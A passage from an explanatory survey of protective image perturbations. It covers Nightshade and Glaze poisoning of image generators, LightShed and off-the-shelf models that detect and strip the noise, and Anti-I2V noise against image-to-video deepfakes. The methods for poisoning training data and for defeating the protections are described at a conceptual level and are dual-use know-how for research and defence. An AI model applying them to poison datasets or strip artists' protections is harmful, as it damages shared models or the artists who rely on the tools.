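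In the Nightshade paper's study, 185 people rated how well images from the poisoned generators matched their prompts. This measures whether the poison worked, not whether people could see it in the original artwork. The main evidence on visibility is the LPIPS limit of 0.07, only slightly below the average of 0.09 for RAID's perturbations at 8/255. The limit is weak evidence of invisibility because Nightshade optimizes its perturbations to satisfy it.

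Users of the tool can choose the poison's strength. A photographer who tried it for The Phoblographer noted that higher settings could visibly alter a photograph. The University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* quotes the developers as saying that artists will tolerate large perturbations because losing their style would be devastating. For an artist, the risk of visible noise is a less attractive picture rather than the discovery an attacker would face.

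That article is about Glaze, an earlier tool from the same group. Someone can take a finished generator, train it a little further on one artist's pictures and use it to imitate the artist. Glaze shifts the pictures' features towards another style, so that the imitation comes out wrong. This protects the artist without affecting the generator's other abilities. Nightshade is meant to damage the generator for everyone who asks for the poisoned concept, which gives companies a reason to avoid scraped pictures altogether. Neither tool can protect a picture that a company has already collected, as Shan confirmed in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade A Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023).

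### LightShed and the advantage of moving second

A company can respond by detecting the noise and subtracting it. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to do both. In the paper's test, the network detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. It then estimated the noise and removed it, leaving an image that a generator could learn from. It also worked against Glaze and other protection tools.

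This detection rate is far better than most detectors of adversarial examples achieve against a determined attacker, because the company can make as much labelled training data as it needs. Anyone can download Nightshade, run it on clean pictures and keep both versions of each, which differ only by what the tool added.

The order of events also favours the company. Carlini and Wagner could adapt their perturbations to each detector, but an artist has to publish first, and the company can then build a detector for copies the artist can no longer change. By June 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to a statement from the University of Cambridge. A new version of either tool would not protect the pictures they had already posted, and LightShed's developers could use that version to generate new pairs.

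Many artists would be satisfied if a company found Nightshade in a picture and threw the picture away. Removing Nightshade is the real threat, because it lets the company keep the picture. Foerster and colleagues say they want to prompt better protection, and they share their code only on request and for research.

Another option is to train the generator to resist the noise, which removes the need to find the poisoned pictures. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) hardened the image encoder, the part that Nightshade attacks, and kept the poison's success rate low even with more poisoned pictures or larger perturbations.

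### The makers' reply

The Chicago group has contested some of the removal methods. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the code for IMPRESS, a method for removing Glaze from pictures, and reported several limitations. Another method, which added random noise to a picture and then enlarged it with an image generator, worked better. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the group responded with Glaze 2.1, which it said was more resistant, and noted that this kind of cleaning also lowers picture quality. *GLEAN* then presented a removal network trained on Glaze 2.1. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* reports that Nightshade's noise survives cropping, compression and smoothing, but a network trained to recognise the noise is a much stronger test.

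The makers also argue more generally that the tool doesn't have to be unbeatable. In a statement quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), before LightShed existed, they said they wanted to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to train on, until licensing became a sensible alternative. LightShed weakens that argument without refuting it. A company now has to run every scraped picture through a detector and keep the detector up to date, but this may cost far less than licensing the pictures.

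Removing protective noise may be getting even easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes*, from February 2026, reports that ordinary image-editing models can do it, although they weren't built for that purpose. In a user study on pictures protected by another tool, Mist, these models did better than LightShed. A company that uses them doesn't need to collect examples from each protection tool.

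### Protecting a photograph from being animated

Some protective noise disrupts the output of a trained model rather than its training. Image-to-video generators can turn a single photograph of a person into a fake video, using the photograph as the first frame. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the photograph so that the later frames degrade. Ordinary pixel noise works poorly here because the generator removes noise over many steps and keeps the frames consistent with one another.

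*Anti-I2V* instead adds noise to the two colour channels of the L\*a\*b\* system, leaving the lightness channel alone, and to the picture's broad, low-frequency patterns, which are harder to smooth away. It then limits the total change to each red, green and blue value. It optimises the noise to make the generator's deeper layers respond like its third layer, which carries almost no information about what the picture shows.

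Vu and colleagues argue that colour noise is less perceptible than changes in brightness and survives blurring and JPEG compression better. But low-frequency changes could show up as faint patches on skin or a plain wall. People may also notice changes that stay within an L\*a\*b\* budget. Participants in SCOOTER easily spotted colour changes, though those were much larger.
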